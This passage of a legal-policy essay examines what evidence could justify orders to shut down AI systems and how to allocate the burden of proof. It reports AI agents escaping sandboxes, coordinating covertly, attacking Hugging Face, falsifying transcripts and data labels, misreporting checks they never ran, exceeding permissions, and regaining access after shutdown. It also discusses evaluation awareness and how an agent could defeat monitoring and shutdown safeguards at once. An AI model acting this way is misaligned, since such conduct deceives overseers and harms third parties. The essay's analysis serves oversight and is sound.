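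The public evidence about Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, is OpenAI's decision to suspend its launch. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that OpenAI did so because of this sort of behaviour. A company has little reason to hold back a product over a problem it doesn't have, so a court could give the decision some weight, as the Supreme Court did with Leroy Hendricks's admission. But the court could not learn from it how often the model went out of scope or how clear its instructions were.

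### Reporting truthfully

A system that misbehaves is easier to manage if it admits what it did than if it hides it. To test honesty, evaluators give a model a task where they already know the facts, then check the model's account against them. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model gets a task that would normally need a search tool, but the tool is unavailable. The model fails if its final answer doesn't acknowledge that the tool was missing. GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. In coding tasks that OpenAI chose because they were likely to elicit false claims, such as reports of checks the model never ran, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra.

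A customer can use ratios like these to choose between two models, but a court can't use them to determine how often either one lies. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported counts from a simulated research task. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17 per cent, and Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated false claims to a human or withheld a correction.

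Apollo also ran the task 20,000 times with instructions that explained the harm inaccurate data would cause, and Astra falsified nothing. At its earlier rate, one would expect about 34 falsifications in that many runs, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. This result puts an upper bound of about 0.015 per cent on the falsification rate, but only for this task with that explanation included. The bound does not hold even for the same task without the explanation, as the 17 earlier failures show.

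### When the test differs from real use

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that expects to be graded may behave well for that reason, and so look better than it is. Apollo found mentions of being evaluated in Astra's written reasoning in 50.6 per cent of samples at the highest reasoning setting. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way, partly because of these mentions and partly because its testing lasted only three days.

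Awareness of being tested can also make a system look worse than it is. A model that attacks a website because it correctly believes the site is fake may leave real ones alone. AISI regards this as the main limitation of its results on Astra, which often considered whether its surroundings were simulated and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation.

A model can be wrong about what is real. OpenAI describes a test by the security company Irregular in which the fictional target had the same name as a real website. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them, and one exploited the real site after mistaking it for part of the exercise. The mistake explains the model's behaviour, but a real site was still exploited, so a court should not ignore a failure just because the model described its surroundings as fake.

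Hiding the test from the model is difficult. AISI took some precautions when it put an agent in a sealed environment in April 2026, but the agent still identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. OpenAI tried to avoid the problem by replaying real work. It took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had Astra and Sol complete that step with simulated tools. An automated monitor looked for serious misconduct, meaning something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one flagged case, a user had asked about duplicate notifications, and Astra used a service's secret key to read messages without asking permission.

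The monitor raised serious flags in 34 of Astra's tasks (0.063 per cent) and 73 of Sol's (0.135 per cent). At Astra's rate, a million such tasks would produce about 630 serious flags. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 per cent of the tasks, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original conversations, so the replay did not fully hide that it was a test. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed signs of awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. That strengthens the comparison, but the exclusion removes only tasks in which a model wrote down its awareness, and OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning tends to be shorter and less informative than Sol's.

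Evaluators also often switch off safeguards. AISI disables the filters that block dangerous cyber requests because it wants to measure the most a model can do, so its results may overstate what a customer could get from the public product. A test with every safeguard on can understate the danger, since someone may find a jailbreak or run stolen weights without the filters. The right test depends on which danger the official is worried about. For example, the company's filters are irrelevant if she thinks the weights have leaked.

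AISI's newest result, from December 2026, shows how many conditions can separate a test from ordinary use. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened simulated company network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The 3/*n* shortcut is rough with so few runs, but by exact calculation, 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 22 per cent.

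The models had their safeguards disabled, and an error in the network gave them more access at the start than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that no person or AI was responding to the attack and the network was small and unlike most companies' networks. AISI also tested a pre-release version, and TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* relays OpenAI's statement that the released model has stricter safeguards.

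The models took over the network on AISI's instructions, so regardless of these caveats, the result is not evidence of lost control. A perfect score is evidence of capability, not propensity, and therefore bears on the danger element.

A test could also miss dangers that would appear under conditions more favorable to the system. AISI reports that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability, so a model that fails under a low limit may succeed under a higher one. Customers may also give a system tools, permissions and contact with other agents that it didn't have in the test. A result therefore describes a particular version of a model with particular instructions, tools and safeguards. An official who relies on it has to show that the system she wants to stop is similar enough to the one tested.

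### What a court could take from the results

Failures are stronger evidence than clean runs. No number of clean runs could prove a company's claim that its system always stays within its limits, but one well-documented violation of a clear instruction refutes it. A single failure does not show that violations are common, so a court would still want the rate of violations over many runs under stated conditions.

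Evaluators can put a model in the same situation 500 times, change one sentence of its instructions, and run it 500 times more. Courts that commit people have nothing comparable, which is one reason the offences in *Tilley* were so hard to interpret. AISI's results on Astra are useful because they allow this kind of comparison. A court could reasonably find from them that Astra, without its usual safeguards, often exceeded its scope when the limits were vague and rarely did when they were explicit.

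That finding bears on the reason for having a control element. If a clear prohibition nearly eliminates the failures, the operator can restore much of the control by writing better instructions, and a court could require it to. But if a model keeps breaking a limit that its instructions state plainly, as some did in the shutdown experiments, better instructions won't be enough. Such a result is about as close as a test can come to showing serious difficulty in controlling behaviour, and it doesn't require anyone to decide whether software has a will.

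Even the residual 0.4 per cent would be alarming for a system that can enter other people's networks thousands of times a day, though it would be trivial for one that sorts holiday photographs. The tests don't determine how much unreliability the law should tolerate.

A clean test record covers only the temptations that the test's designers thought of, much as the prisoner's good conduct in *Antone* covered only limited temptations. AISI based its Astra test on incidents that had already happened. It acknowledges that a full assessment would also have to find failures no earlier model had shown, and calls that an urgent open question. Until someone answers it, clean results are best read as showing only that known problems are absent.

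These tests show little about operator control. They measure how a model responds to an instruction, not whether the operator would notice a problem, whether anyone on duty would have authority to act, or whether a copy would still be running afterwards. Perez stresses that control over an agent is divided among many actors, and a test of the model examines only one part of that arrangement. OpenAI left out the wider safeguards around the model when it tested whether the model obeys restrictions, so those tests provide almost no evidence of how well the safeguards work.

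AISI's July tests show how far agents' self-control can diverge from an operator's ability to stop them. The agents' misconduct began on 25 July, but AISI did not detect it until 28 July, through general security monitoring that was not designed to watch the tests. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. The rate of unsanctioned actions could not have predicted how long AISI would take to detect the misconduct or to stop it.

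AISI concluded that good containment should not depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries. To find out whether an operator has such containment, an official would have to test the operator's staff and equipment as well as its model.

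## What incidents and shutdown drills can show

Records of real operation can supply the evidence about operator control that tests of a model leave out. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face produced unusually many such records because the victim, the operator and outside investigators all published accounts.

### The Hugging Face attack, stage by stage

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release on ExploitGym, which measures whether models can find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards for the test. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, without internet access, but many got software packages from the same internal service. In its technical report of 26 August 2026, OpenAI describes how agents used that service to leave each other messages and to get out of their isolation.

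The warnings began well before the attack. On 26 May agents used the service to reach the internet, which was forbidden, and around the same time an internal team saw this access and some of the messages. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. The staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym and recognised the improvised message board, but advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity knocked out the service. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service, so they took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

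Agents were back on the internet the next day, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into the systems that run Hugging Face's live service. Schneier (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The reconstruction starts on 9 July and probably includes preparations elsewhere. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July, the company detected the intrusion that week, closed the flaws the agents had used and replaced the stolen credentials. It knew that an autonomous agent was responsible, but it did not know whose agent it was.

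OpenAI did not know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own research infrastructure. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. They asked Hugging Face about the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two because of the attack. The discovery came nine days after agents first got into Hugging Face and a week after the attack ended. Perez's figure of four days counts from Hugging Face's public disclosure.

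The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents obtained a large number of secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work that used models in the research model's family. They later found one more version of the model, which had little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July.

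The table applies the five questions about operator control to each stage.

| Question | Warnings, 26 May to 7 July | Attack and aftermath, 8 to 18 July | Response, 19 to 29 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI know what the agents were doing? | In part | No | Yes, from 20 July |
| Could it give them a command? | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Would they have obeyed? | Untested | Untested | Untested |
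| Could it stop them without their obedience? | Yes, but staff let the run continue on 27 June | Probably, but it saw no reason to | Yes |
| Could it confirm that none were still running? | Not shown | Not shown | Not before 29 July |

Commands and obedience are untested because responders ended the runs themselves instead of telling the agents to stop.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having both missed warning signs and failed to act on them, which are different failures. On 27 June the staff on call knew about the message board and could have stopped the run, but they let it continue. Their decision is easier to understand because an agent that scans a network during a hacking test looks much like an agent doing its job. But by OpenAI's account, the leaders responsible for incident response, who had the most authority to act,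 still did not appreciate the message board's existence or significance in early July.

Ending the runs did not undo everything the agents had done. On 19 July, agents using a different model found keys that earlier agents had left in storage and used them to regain administrator access. To confirm that it has stopped a system, an operator therefore has to look for stolen keys and new accounts as well as running copies.

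An official who had seen Hugging Face's evidence on 16 July could have proved that some system was dangerous, but not that its operator had lost control, because nobody knew who the operator was. If she had asked OpenAI that day whether its agents were under control, the company might sincerely have said yes.

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating part of the incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. This is strong evidence of poor self-control among the agents. But the researchers did not examine how OpenAI investigated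 the incident or what it planned to fix, and they did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the decision of 27 June and the timings on 19 July. Its account is believable in outline, since a company has little reason to invent an alert that it failed to act on.

It is also unclear how much Hugging Face contributed to ending the attack. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, before the last recorded actions in Hugging Face's systems, and Wijk and his colleagues could not establish why.

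The delay was longer in another case, which involved an Australian Medicare portal. The access took place in June 2026 and was discovered in August, and the Australian government was notified in September. For the first two months, even an operator with an excellent off switch would have had no reason to use it.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify a broader set of incidents, although his data end in May 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm. If a company withdrew a system only after the harm was complete, he did not count that as a stop.

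Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents he kept. In the other 241, companies chose to stop it in 76, government agencies stopped it in 58, courts in 41, platforms or cloud providers in 34, and automatic cut-offs inside the system in only 32. People and institutions made most of the stops, so an inspection of the automatic cut-off alone covers only the least common means.

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, one was available and nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 and technology in 126. Authority was missing in 92 per cent of the cases of economic harm, but in only 20 per cent of the cases of physical harm.

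Autonomous systems are the most relevant to a shutdown law, and Perez's figures allow a rough count for them. Of 120 incidents involving such systems, 82 ended without a stop. The technology to stop the system was missing in 30 of those and the authority in 5. In the other 47, somebody could have stopped the system but did not, so control went unused more often than it was missing. Perez counts a stop as available if anyone could have brought it about, including a regulator, so these 47 cases do not necessarily involve operators who ignored an off switch. The figures are also limited evidence about software agents, which account for only 6 of the 30 cases where technology was missing, compared with 23 for vehicles and robots.

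Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted interruption. A Cruise taxi pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and the Grok chatbot kept returning to a political topic in 2025 despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Two cases are too few to estimate how often such resistance succeeds.

The coding also has weaknesses. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60 per cent. Perez resolved the disagreements by rules he had fixed beforehand, and judged the incidents involving autonomous systems or physical harm himself. He also re-examined 24 difficult cases in which the models had agreed, and changed the coding in five. Two models can make the same mistake, so their agreement does not prove that the coding is correct. They agreed less often on how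 autonomous a system was than on what had stopped it, so the count of 47 is approximate.

The models could also code only what public reports contained. Perez notes that early accounts of the Hugging Face attack described a single system straying from its task, but that the August reports instead described hundreds of cooperating agents. Anyone coding the incident in July would have got it wrong. Most incidents in the database are never investigated as thoroughly, and press reports rarely reveal what an operator's staff knew.

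### Cutting the power and finding the copies

If the operator can't or won't stop a system, someone else might cut its electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University, concludes that American officials could not lawfully do this fast enough.

They list six escalating measures: detection, revoking the system's network access and credentials, shutting down the model, shutting down the data centre, compelling network companies to disconnect the system, and cutting the power. Each can fail. An agent may have credentials that nobody knows about, or copies on computers that the developer doesn't control. A data centre's operator may be unwilling to act or impossible to reach. Disconnecting the agent from the network takes the cooperation of many private companies, and one missed route can be enough for it to continue.

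The paper identifies five ways an order to cut the power could fail. They include the difficulty of finding the computers the agent is using, backup power at data centres, and uncertainty about who has the legal authority to act. Backup power kept data centres running in two recent events that cut their grid connection, and it also makes them harder to stop from outside.

Colgan and his colleagues give an example in which a mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial hacking and runs it in rented data-centre space. The agent, which they do not assume to be superintelligent, breaks into a few hundred organisations and gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The model's developer has no operational control over the adapted agent. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so the sites where such an agent could run are smaller,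 more numerous and harder to find than those used for training.

The paper also undermines the common practice of multiplying safeguards' failure rates to estimate the chance that they all fail. Suppose an operator has four safeguards, and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all four will fail together one time in 10,000. But a capable agent might deceive the staff, compromise the shutdown tools and falsify the monitoring as part of one plan. The chance that all four fail could then be far closer to one in ten. An official should ask whether one cause could defeat several safeguards at once.

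Governments would need other tools to stop activity across many sites. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades the readiness of measures that a coordinated halt might require. It identifies no technological obstacle to tracking shipments of AI chips or inspecting data centres. Protecting model weights from theft gets a medium grade, meaning it still needs significant work. Chips that can verify their own location get a low grade, meaning the technology lacks even a working prototype. The grades are preliminary, and a high grade means only that a measure is feasible, not that anyone has put it in place. On this assessment, an authority could send inspectors to a known data centre but could not rely on chips to reveal an unknown one.

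Barnett and his colleagues also warn that control of a model could become impossible once its weights have spread. They give low grades to two measures that could limit the damage from leaked weights: building models that run only on particular hardware, and building models that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes. Colgan and his colleagues add that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can move to other computers faster than officials can detect it and issue an order.

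### Evidence an authority could demand

*Action logs* are the main evidence of whether an operator knows what its system is doing, and they can also show whether the system obeyed earlier commands. Hugging Face used them to reconstruct the attack and identify the credentials the agents had touched. But the agents had studied how to alter their own transcripts, because they wrongly believed that the test's automated scorer would read them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts the team evaluated, always on a small scale. An authority should therefore compare the operator's logs with records that the agent could not have changed, such as those kept by a cloud company or a victim.

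Accurate logs of actions can also leave the motive unclear. Hugging Face inferred that the agents had attacked it to steal the solutions to the test. Wijk and his colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked. The motive affects how to prevent another attack, because securing the solutions better would not remove the agents' interest in the scorer.

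OpenAI's systems had logged much of the relevant activity, but its leaders did not understand it in time. An authority should therefore also ask when a person first read the important entries and what that person did next. The authority may also need its own tools for reading logs. When Hugging Face tried to analyse its logs with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests, so it had to use an open-weight model on its own computers.

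*Records of access and copies* help establish whether the operator can stop the system without its cooperation, because they show who holds the necessary permissions. They also help establish whether a copy could still be running. But an operator can list only the copies and accounts it knows about. OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and their first sweep missed a version of the model. Comparing the operator's list with independent records of computing use could expose some omissions, but not a copy running on a stranger's machine.

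Proof that a model has been deleted is even weaker. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo company, to delete face-recognition models it had developed from users' photographs without proper consent. Perez explains that the order relied on the company's sworn statement that it had complied, because an outsider can't readily confirm that every copy of a model is gone. Managers have a reason to be honest, since a false statement would be perjury, but they may not know about every copy.

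Timed shutdown drills test whether staff can stop a system without its cooperation. A drill that starts the clock when a manager gives the order would have missed the worst delays in July. Eight days passed between the first break-in at Hugging Face and the alert that led to its discovery. OpenAI began stopping runs five and a half hours after the alert, and took another ten days to shut down the last known version of the model.

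A more useful drill would start with the misconduct. An inspector could, without warning the staff on duty, have a harmless test agent contact a server that its instructions put off limits. The inspector would then time how long the staff took to notice, decide to act, end every process and show that none remained. If the inspector also hid a second copy of the agent on another machine, the drill would test the operator's records of copies too.

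Such a drill could test OpenAI's new procedures. When staff receive the most serious alerts, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That reverses the presumption of 27 June, when the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. In August, however, OpenAI was still developing the tools to find and halt evaluations across the company. It also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That may be right, but OpenAI now knows what it should have been looking for, so an unannounced drill would be better evidence.

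A successful drill can be misleading if the test agent does not try to avoid shutdown. On 19 July the real agents had administrator access to parts of the infrastructure they ran on, so a drill on intact infrastructure would be easier than the emergency. Ten successful drills in a row are also compatible with a failure rate as high as 26 per cent, by the same exact calculation used for AISI's twelve runs.

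*Proof that fallback services work* indicates that the operator can switch off the AI system without causing another emergency. Gruetzemacher argues that decision-makers are more likely to authorise a drastic shutdown if they know that the resulting harm will be manageable. A hospital could demonstrate that its fallback works by running its real schedule for a day with the AI system off. If the fallback relies on the same model, it would pass a test that turned off only the main service, then fail when an order stopped the model. A short test on a quiet Sunday could also hide a shortage of staff who know the manual procedure.

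A service can also return before the danger has passed. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident over its package service and had a rebuilt version online about five and a half hours later. Agents reached the internet again within two days. The quick recovery was good evidence that OpenAI could restore the service, but not that it had contained the agents.

*Independent inspection* could help to answer all five questions if the inspectors choose what to examine. Wijk and his colleagues had unusually good access, including more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but OpenAI set the scope of their work and could remove non-public information from their report. They stated that the report noted every redaction important to their conclusions. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They took no payment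 but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They stood by their conclusions, but acknowledged that they had made some judgement calls about drafting and redaction partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

Inspectors with a legal right of entry would not need an invitation, but they would still need time. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. In an emergency, an official might have only the operator's logs and a recent drill, but a full investigation could later inform the decision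 on whether to let the system run again.

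## Who must prove what, how firmly and when

An official who wants to stop an AI system will rarely have complete evidence. The law therefore has to specify how sure she must be and which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

### Standards of proof and the risk of error

In December 1975, police in Texas arrested Frank Addington for threatening his mother, and she asked a court to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely. He conceded that he was mentally ill but denied that he was probably dangerous. He argued that the state should have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial. The Texas Supreme Court required only a *preponderance of the evidence*, which means showing that the state's case was more likely true than not. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected both standards and required at least "clear and convincing" evidence.

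The Court reasoned that a standard of proof divides the risk of a mistake between the two sides. When two companies argue over money, society has little stake in which of them wins, so they share the risk about equally. In a criminal trial, the state bears almost all of the risk because the defendant has so much to lose. Commitment takes away a person's liberty and can leave a stigma, so the Court held that the person should not have to share the risk equally with the state.

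The Court did not require the criminal standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt, for three main reasons. Commitment is not punishment. Doctors and relatives continue to see the patient afterwards, so they can notice and correct a mistake. And the criminal standard suits "specific, knowable facts", such as whether a man fired a gun, whereas a finding of danger depends on how psychiatrists interpret the facts. Because psychiatric diagnosis is fallible, the Court doubted that a state could ever prove danger beyond reasonable doubt, and it feared that requiring such proof would leave very ill people without treatment.

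The last reason is open to doubt. *Clear but Unconvincing*, an article on the case, argues that the Court should have required proof beyond reasonable doubt. Some states already required it in 1979, and Kansas later committed Leroy Hendricks under that standard, so it can evidently be met. The choice of standard may also matter less than it seems. The Court acknowledged finding no study that compared how juries apply the three standards.

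A state may have less to prove if the person it wants to confine has already done something dangerous. In *Jones v. United States* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the indefinite commitment of a man acquitted by reason of insanity, although his insanity had been proved only by a preponderance of the evidence. The Court treated his crime, trying to steal a jacket, as evidence of danger, and he could seek release at a hearing within 50 days. An AI law could similarly require less proof after a serious incident, but it would have to define "serious" carefully so that a minor incident would not lower the standard.

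### Which standard suits an order against an AI system

A shutdown mostly costs the operator money, and the Court in *Addington* considered the ordinary civil standard adequate for that kind of loss. Users may lose more than money if a hospital depends on the system, but the public may also lose far more if an official wrongly leaves a dangerous system running. Unless some AI systems are persons, *Addington*'s reasoning makes it hard to justify a higher standard than a preponderance of the evidence for a long shutdown. A short shutdown could require less proof.

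The Court's distinction between facts and predictions also applies to AI containment and shutdown orders. Records can establish whether a company's staff took six hours to stop a test agent, but a claim that its system will help someone attack a power grid next year is a prediction. A legislature could require firm proof of the slow response but accept well-supported grounds for the prediction.

How a statute defines the danger an official must prove can matter more than the standard of proof, because the likelihood of a harm is separate from how firmly someone has proved that likelihood. Suppose tests establish beyond doubt that a system has a 1 per cent chance each year of disabling a hospital network. An official who must prove that the system will cause harm loses under any standard, but one who must prove an unacceptable risk may win under all of them.

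Many powers to stop an activity use no courtroom standard of proof. Under the House of Representatives bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security's determination that an incident has occurred would be enough on its own. The Secretary would have to give a company notice and an opportunity for a hearing before fining it, but not before issuing an emergency order to shut its system down. This makes sense in an emergency, because a fine can wait, but it makes less sense if the order is still in force six months later and nobody has had to prove anything.

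Article 93 of the EU AI Act sets a threshold between a bare determination and proof on a preponderance of the evidence. It lets the European Commission request mitigation measures when an evaluation of a model has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. An official needs evidence that others can examine, but doesn't have to show that harm is more likely than not. That seems about right for a temporary containment order, but it would be a weak basis for keeping a system switched off for years.

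On 28 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state judge to halt OpenAI's development of new models until the company had independent safeguards and approval (Walker and Lotz, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, 2026). He contends that OpenAI cannot regulate its own technology properly. According to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026), the state argues that it need only show a substantial likelihood of winning its lawsuit, without separately proving that Floridians would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. That argument relies on a state law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, so a judge could in principle grant the order without finding that anyone had lost control.

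Uthmeier uses OpenAI's own statements to suggest that it has lost control. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) quotes his claim that the defendants "admit that they provide a service without fully knowing how it works". But a company can still be able to switch off a model it doesn't fully understand. The judge had not yet ruled when FOX 13 covered the filing in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*.

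### An illustrative example with numbers

The numbers in this example are invented to show what a legislature would gain and lose by adding a control element. They don't estimate the accuracy of any real test.

Suppose people report 1,000 AI systems as dangerous, and 20 of them truly are. A danger test flags 90 per cent of those 20 and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 980. If danger alone justifies an order, officials issue 18 right orders and 98 wrong ones, and they miss 2 dangerous systems. Only about 16 per cent of the orders are right, because harmless systems far outnumber dangerous ones.

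Now suppose officials must also prove lost control. The control test finds it in 80 per cent of the truly dangerous systems and 20 per cent of the others. The two tests are independent, meaning that a harmless system that fails one is no more likely than other harmless systems to fail the other. On average, officials now issue 14.4 right orders and 19.6 wrong ones, and miss 5.6 dangerous systems.

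The control element has prevented 78.4 wrongful orders and caused 3.6 further misses. It is worthwhile only if a further miss costs less than about 22 times as much as a wrongful order (78.4 ÷ 3.6). If a wrongful order costs $5 million, the break-even point is about $109 million per miss. An agent that sometimes buys the wrong office supplies would do much less damage than that, but a system that could help someone shut down a country's power grid could do far more.

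Even after both findings, only 42 per cent of the orders are right. Dangerous systems are so rare among those reported that two fairly accurate tests do not show that a system is more likely than not to be dangerous. If 200 of the 1,000 systems were dangerous, 69 per cent of orders based on the danger test alone would be right. Adding the control element would then prevent 64 wrongful orders but miss 36 more dangerous systems, which would be worthwhile only if a miss were less than about twice as bad as a wrongful order. The case for the element is therefore strongest when most reports are false alarms.

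The table varies the other assumptions, still with 20 dangerous systems in 1,000.

| Rule and assumption | Right orders | Wrong orders | Misses | Wrongful orders prevented per further miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger alone | 18 | 98 | 2 | – |
| Both, with independent tests | 14.4 | 19.6 | 5.6 | 21.8 |
| Both, but half the control findings copy the danger finding | 16.2 | 58.8 | 3.8 | 21.8 |
| Both, but every control finding copies the danger finding | 18 | 98 | 2 | None prevented |
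| Both, and half the dangers are misuse | 9 | 19.6 | 11 | 8.7 |
| Both, and all the dangers are misuse | 3.6 | 19.6 | 16.4 | 5.4 |

The tests for danger and control share evidence when, for example, an examiner concludes from a report of an alarming incident both that the system is dangerous and that nobody controls it. If this happens in half the cases, the control element still prevents about 22 wrongful orders for each additional miss, but only half as many in total. The official does much the same work for half the benefit. If it happens every time, the control element changes nothing. Critics make this complaint about American courts that infer a man's lack of control from the disorder that makes him dangerous.

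The requirement works less well when the danger comes from misuse. A control test can't distinguish a well-controlled system that a customer misuses from a harmless one, so it indicates lost control in only 20 per cent of either group. If all the dangers are misuse, officials make 3.6 right orders and miss 16.4 dangerous systems. The share of orders that are right is 16 per cent, the same as with the danger test alone, because adding the control test has the same effect as cancelling four in every five orders at random.

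A second danger test by a different laboratory might be more useful than a control test. If it were as accurate as the first and independent of it, requiring both would give 16.2 right orders, 9.8 wrong ones and 3.8 misses. All three figures are better than the control test's, and a second danger test would also work for misuse. In practice, two laboratories may make the same mistakes, for instance because a model recognises both of their tests. But anyone who proposes a control element to reduce false alarms should have to explain why it would do so better than a second danger test.

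### Four ways to arrange the proof

A legislature can ignore whether control has been lost, require the official to prove that it has, or change who must prove what and in what order.

| Design | Who holds the deciding evidence | How fast an order can come | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The official proves danger and lost control first | Mostly the operator | Weeks or months | It misses misuse and may act too late |
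| The official proves danger, and control decides how severe the order is | Often outsiders for danger, the operator for control | As soon as she can prove danger | A false show of control earns too mild an order |
| The law presumes lost control unless the operator demonstrates a stop | The operator, which must produce it | Days | The operator passes a drill that is too easy |
| The official imposes a short hold and proves her full case at a hearing | Outsiders at first, then inspectors | Hours | She keeps renewing the hold, or the hearing comes late |

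#### Proving both elements first

This design is the closest to *Crane*. The official's main difficulty is that the operator has the logs and the off switch. The House of Representatives bill would let the Secretary subpoena documents and take testimony under oath, but a company needs time to comply and may contest the demand in court. The official may also learn of an incident late, because the bill would give a company 15 days to report one after becoming aware of it. The design therefore suits only distant dangers that come from the system's own conduct.

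#### Proving danger first, then grading the order

Here the official proves danger, and the operator offers evidence of control as a reason for a milder order. In the example with independent tests, the 78.4 harmless systems that show good control would face containment instead of shutdown, as would 3.6 truly dangerous ones. Officials would no longer miss those 3.6 altogether, and the number of misses would stay at 2.

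Grading also handles misuse fairly well. An operator that controls its system can carry out a narrow order to close certain accounts or remove a capability. But an operator that presents convincing but false evidence of control will receive an order that its system can evade, so the official should treat a milder order as conditional and make it stricter if the operator fails to comply. Grading would also still leave 98 wrongful orders of one kind or another, which is a good reason to keep containment orders short.

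#### Presuming that control is lost

Under this design, the official still has to prove danger, but nothing about control. The operator has to show that it can notice misconduct, stop the system and confirm that no copy is running. If the operator can't or won't show this, the law treats control as lost, so a company no longer benefits from never testing its off switch.

Lawyers divide the burden of proof into a duty to produce evidence and a duty to persuade the decision-maker. A cautious legislature could give the operator only the duty to produce evidence. The operator would run the drill and hand over the records, but the official would still have to convince a judge that the evidence showed a lack of control. That would solve most of the access problem without making the operator lose every close case.

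OpenAI has an internal presumption of this kind. Its staff must pause an activity unless they can quickly show that a serious alert is false. The monitoring system behind this rule adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power that the monitored activity needs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

The presumption of lost control fails if the drill is too easy. A purchasing agent, for example, might stop on command but hide its thefts between commands. The presumption also fails in cases of misuse, because an operator could pass the drill honestly and avoid the order while its customer kept using the system to design a poison. The developer of an open-weight model could never rebut the presumption, but ordering the developer to stop copies run by strangers would achieve nothing.

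#### Holding first and proving later

An official could impose a hold based on a serious and substantiated concern, then prove her case by a preponderance of the evidence at a hearing two weeks later. In the meantime, the company would preserve its logs, and inspectors could examine them. In the example, a 14-day hold on all 98 wrongly flagged systems would lose 1,372 system-days of service, about one-thirteenth of what would be lost by shutting them all down for six months.

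An official could extend the hold by issuing a new one whenever the last expired, much as the Department of the Interior reissued its drilling moratorium. To keep the hold short in practice, the statute should require new evidence for a second hold and end the first automatically if the hearing doesn't take place on time. Some systems would need a fallback from the first hour, because two weeks without a dispatch system could kill people.

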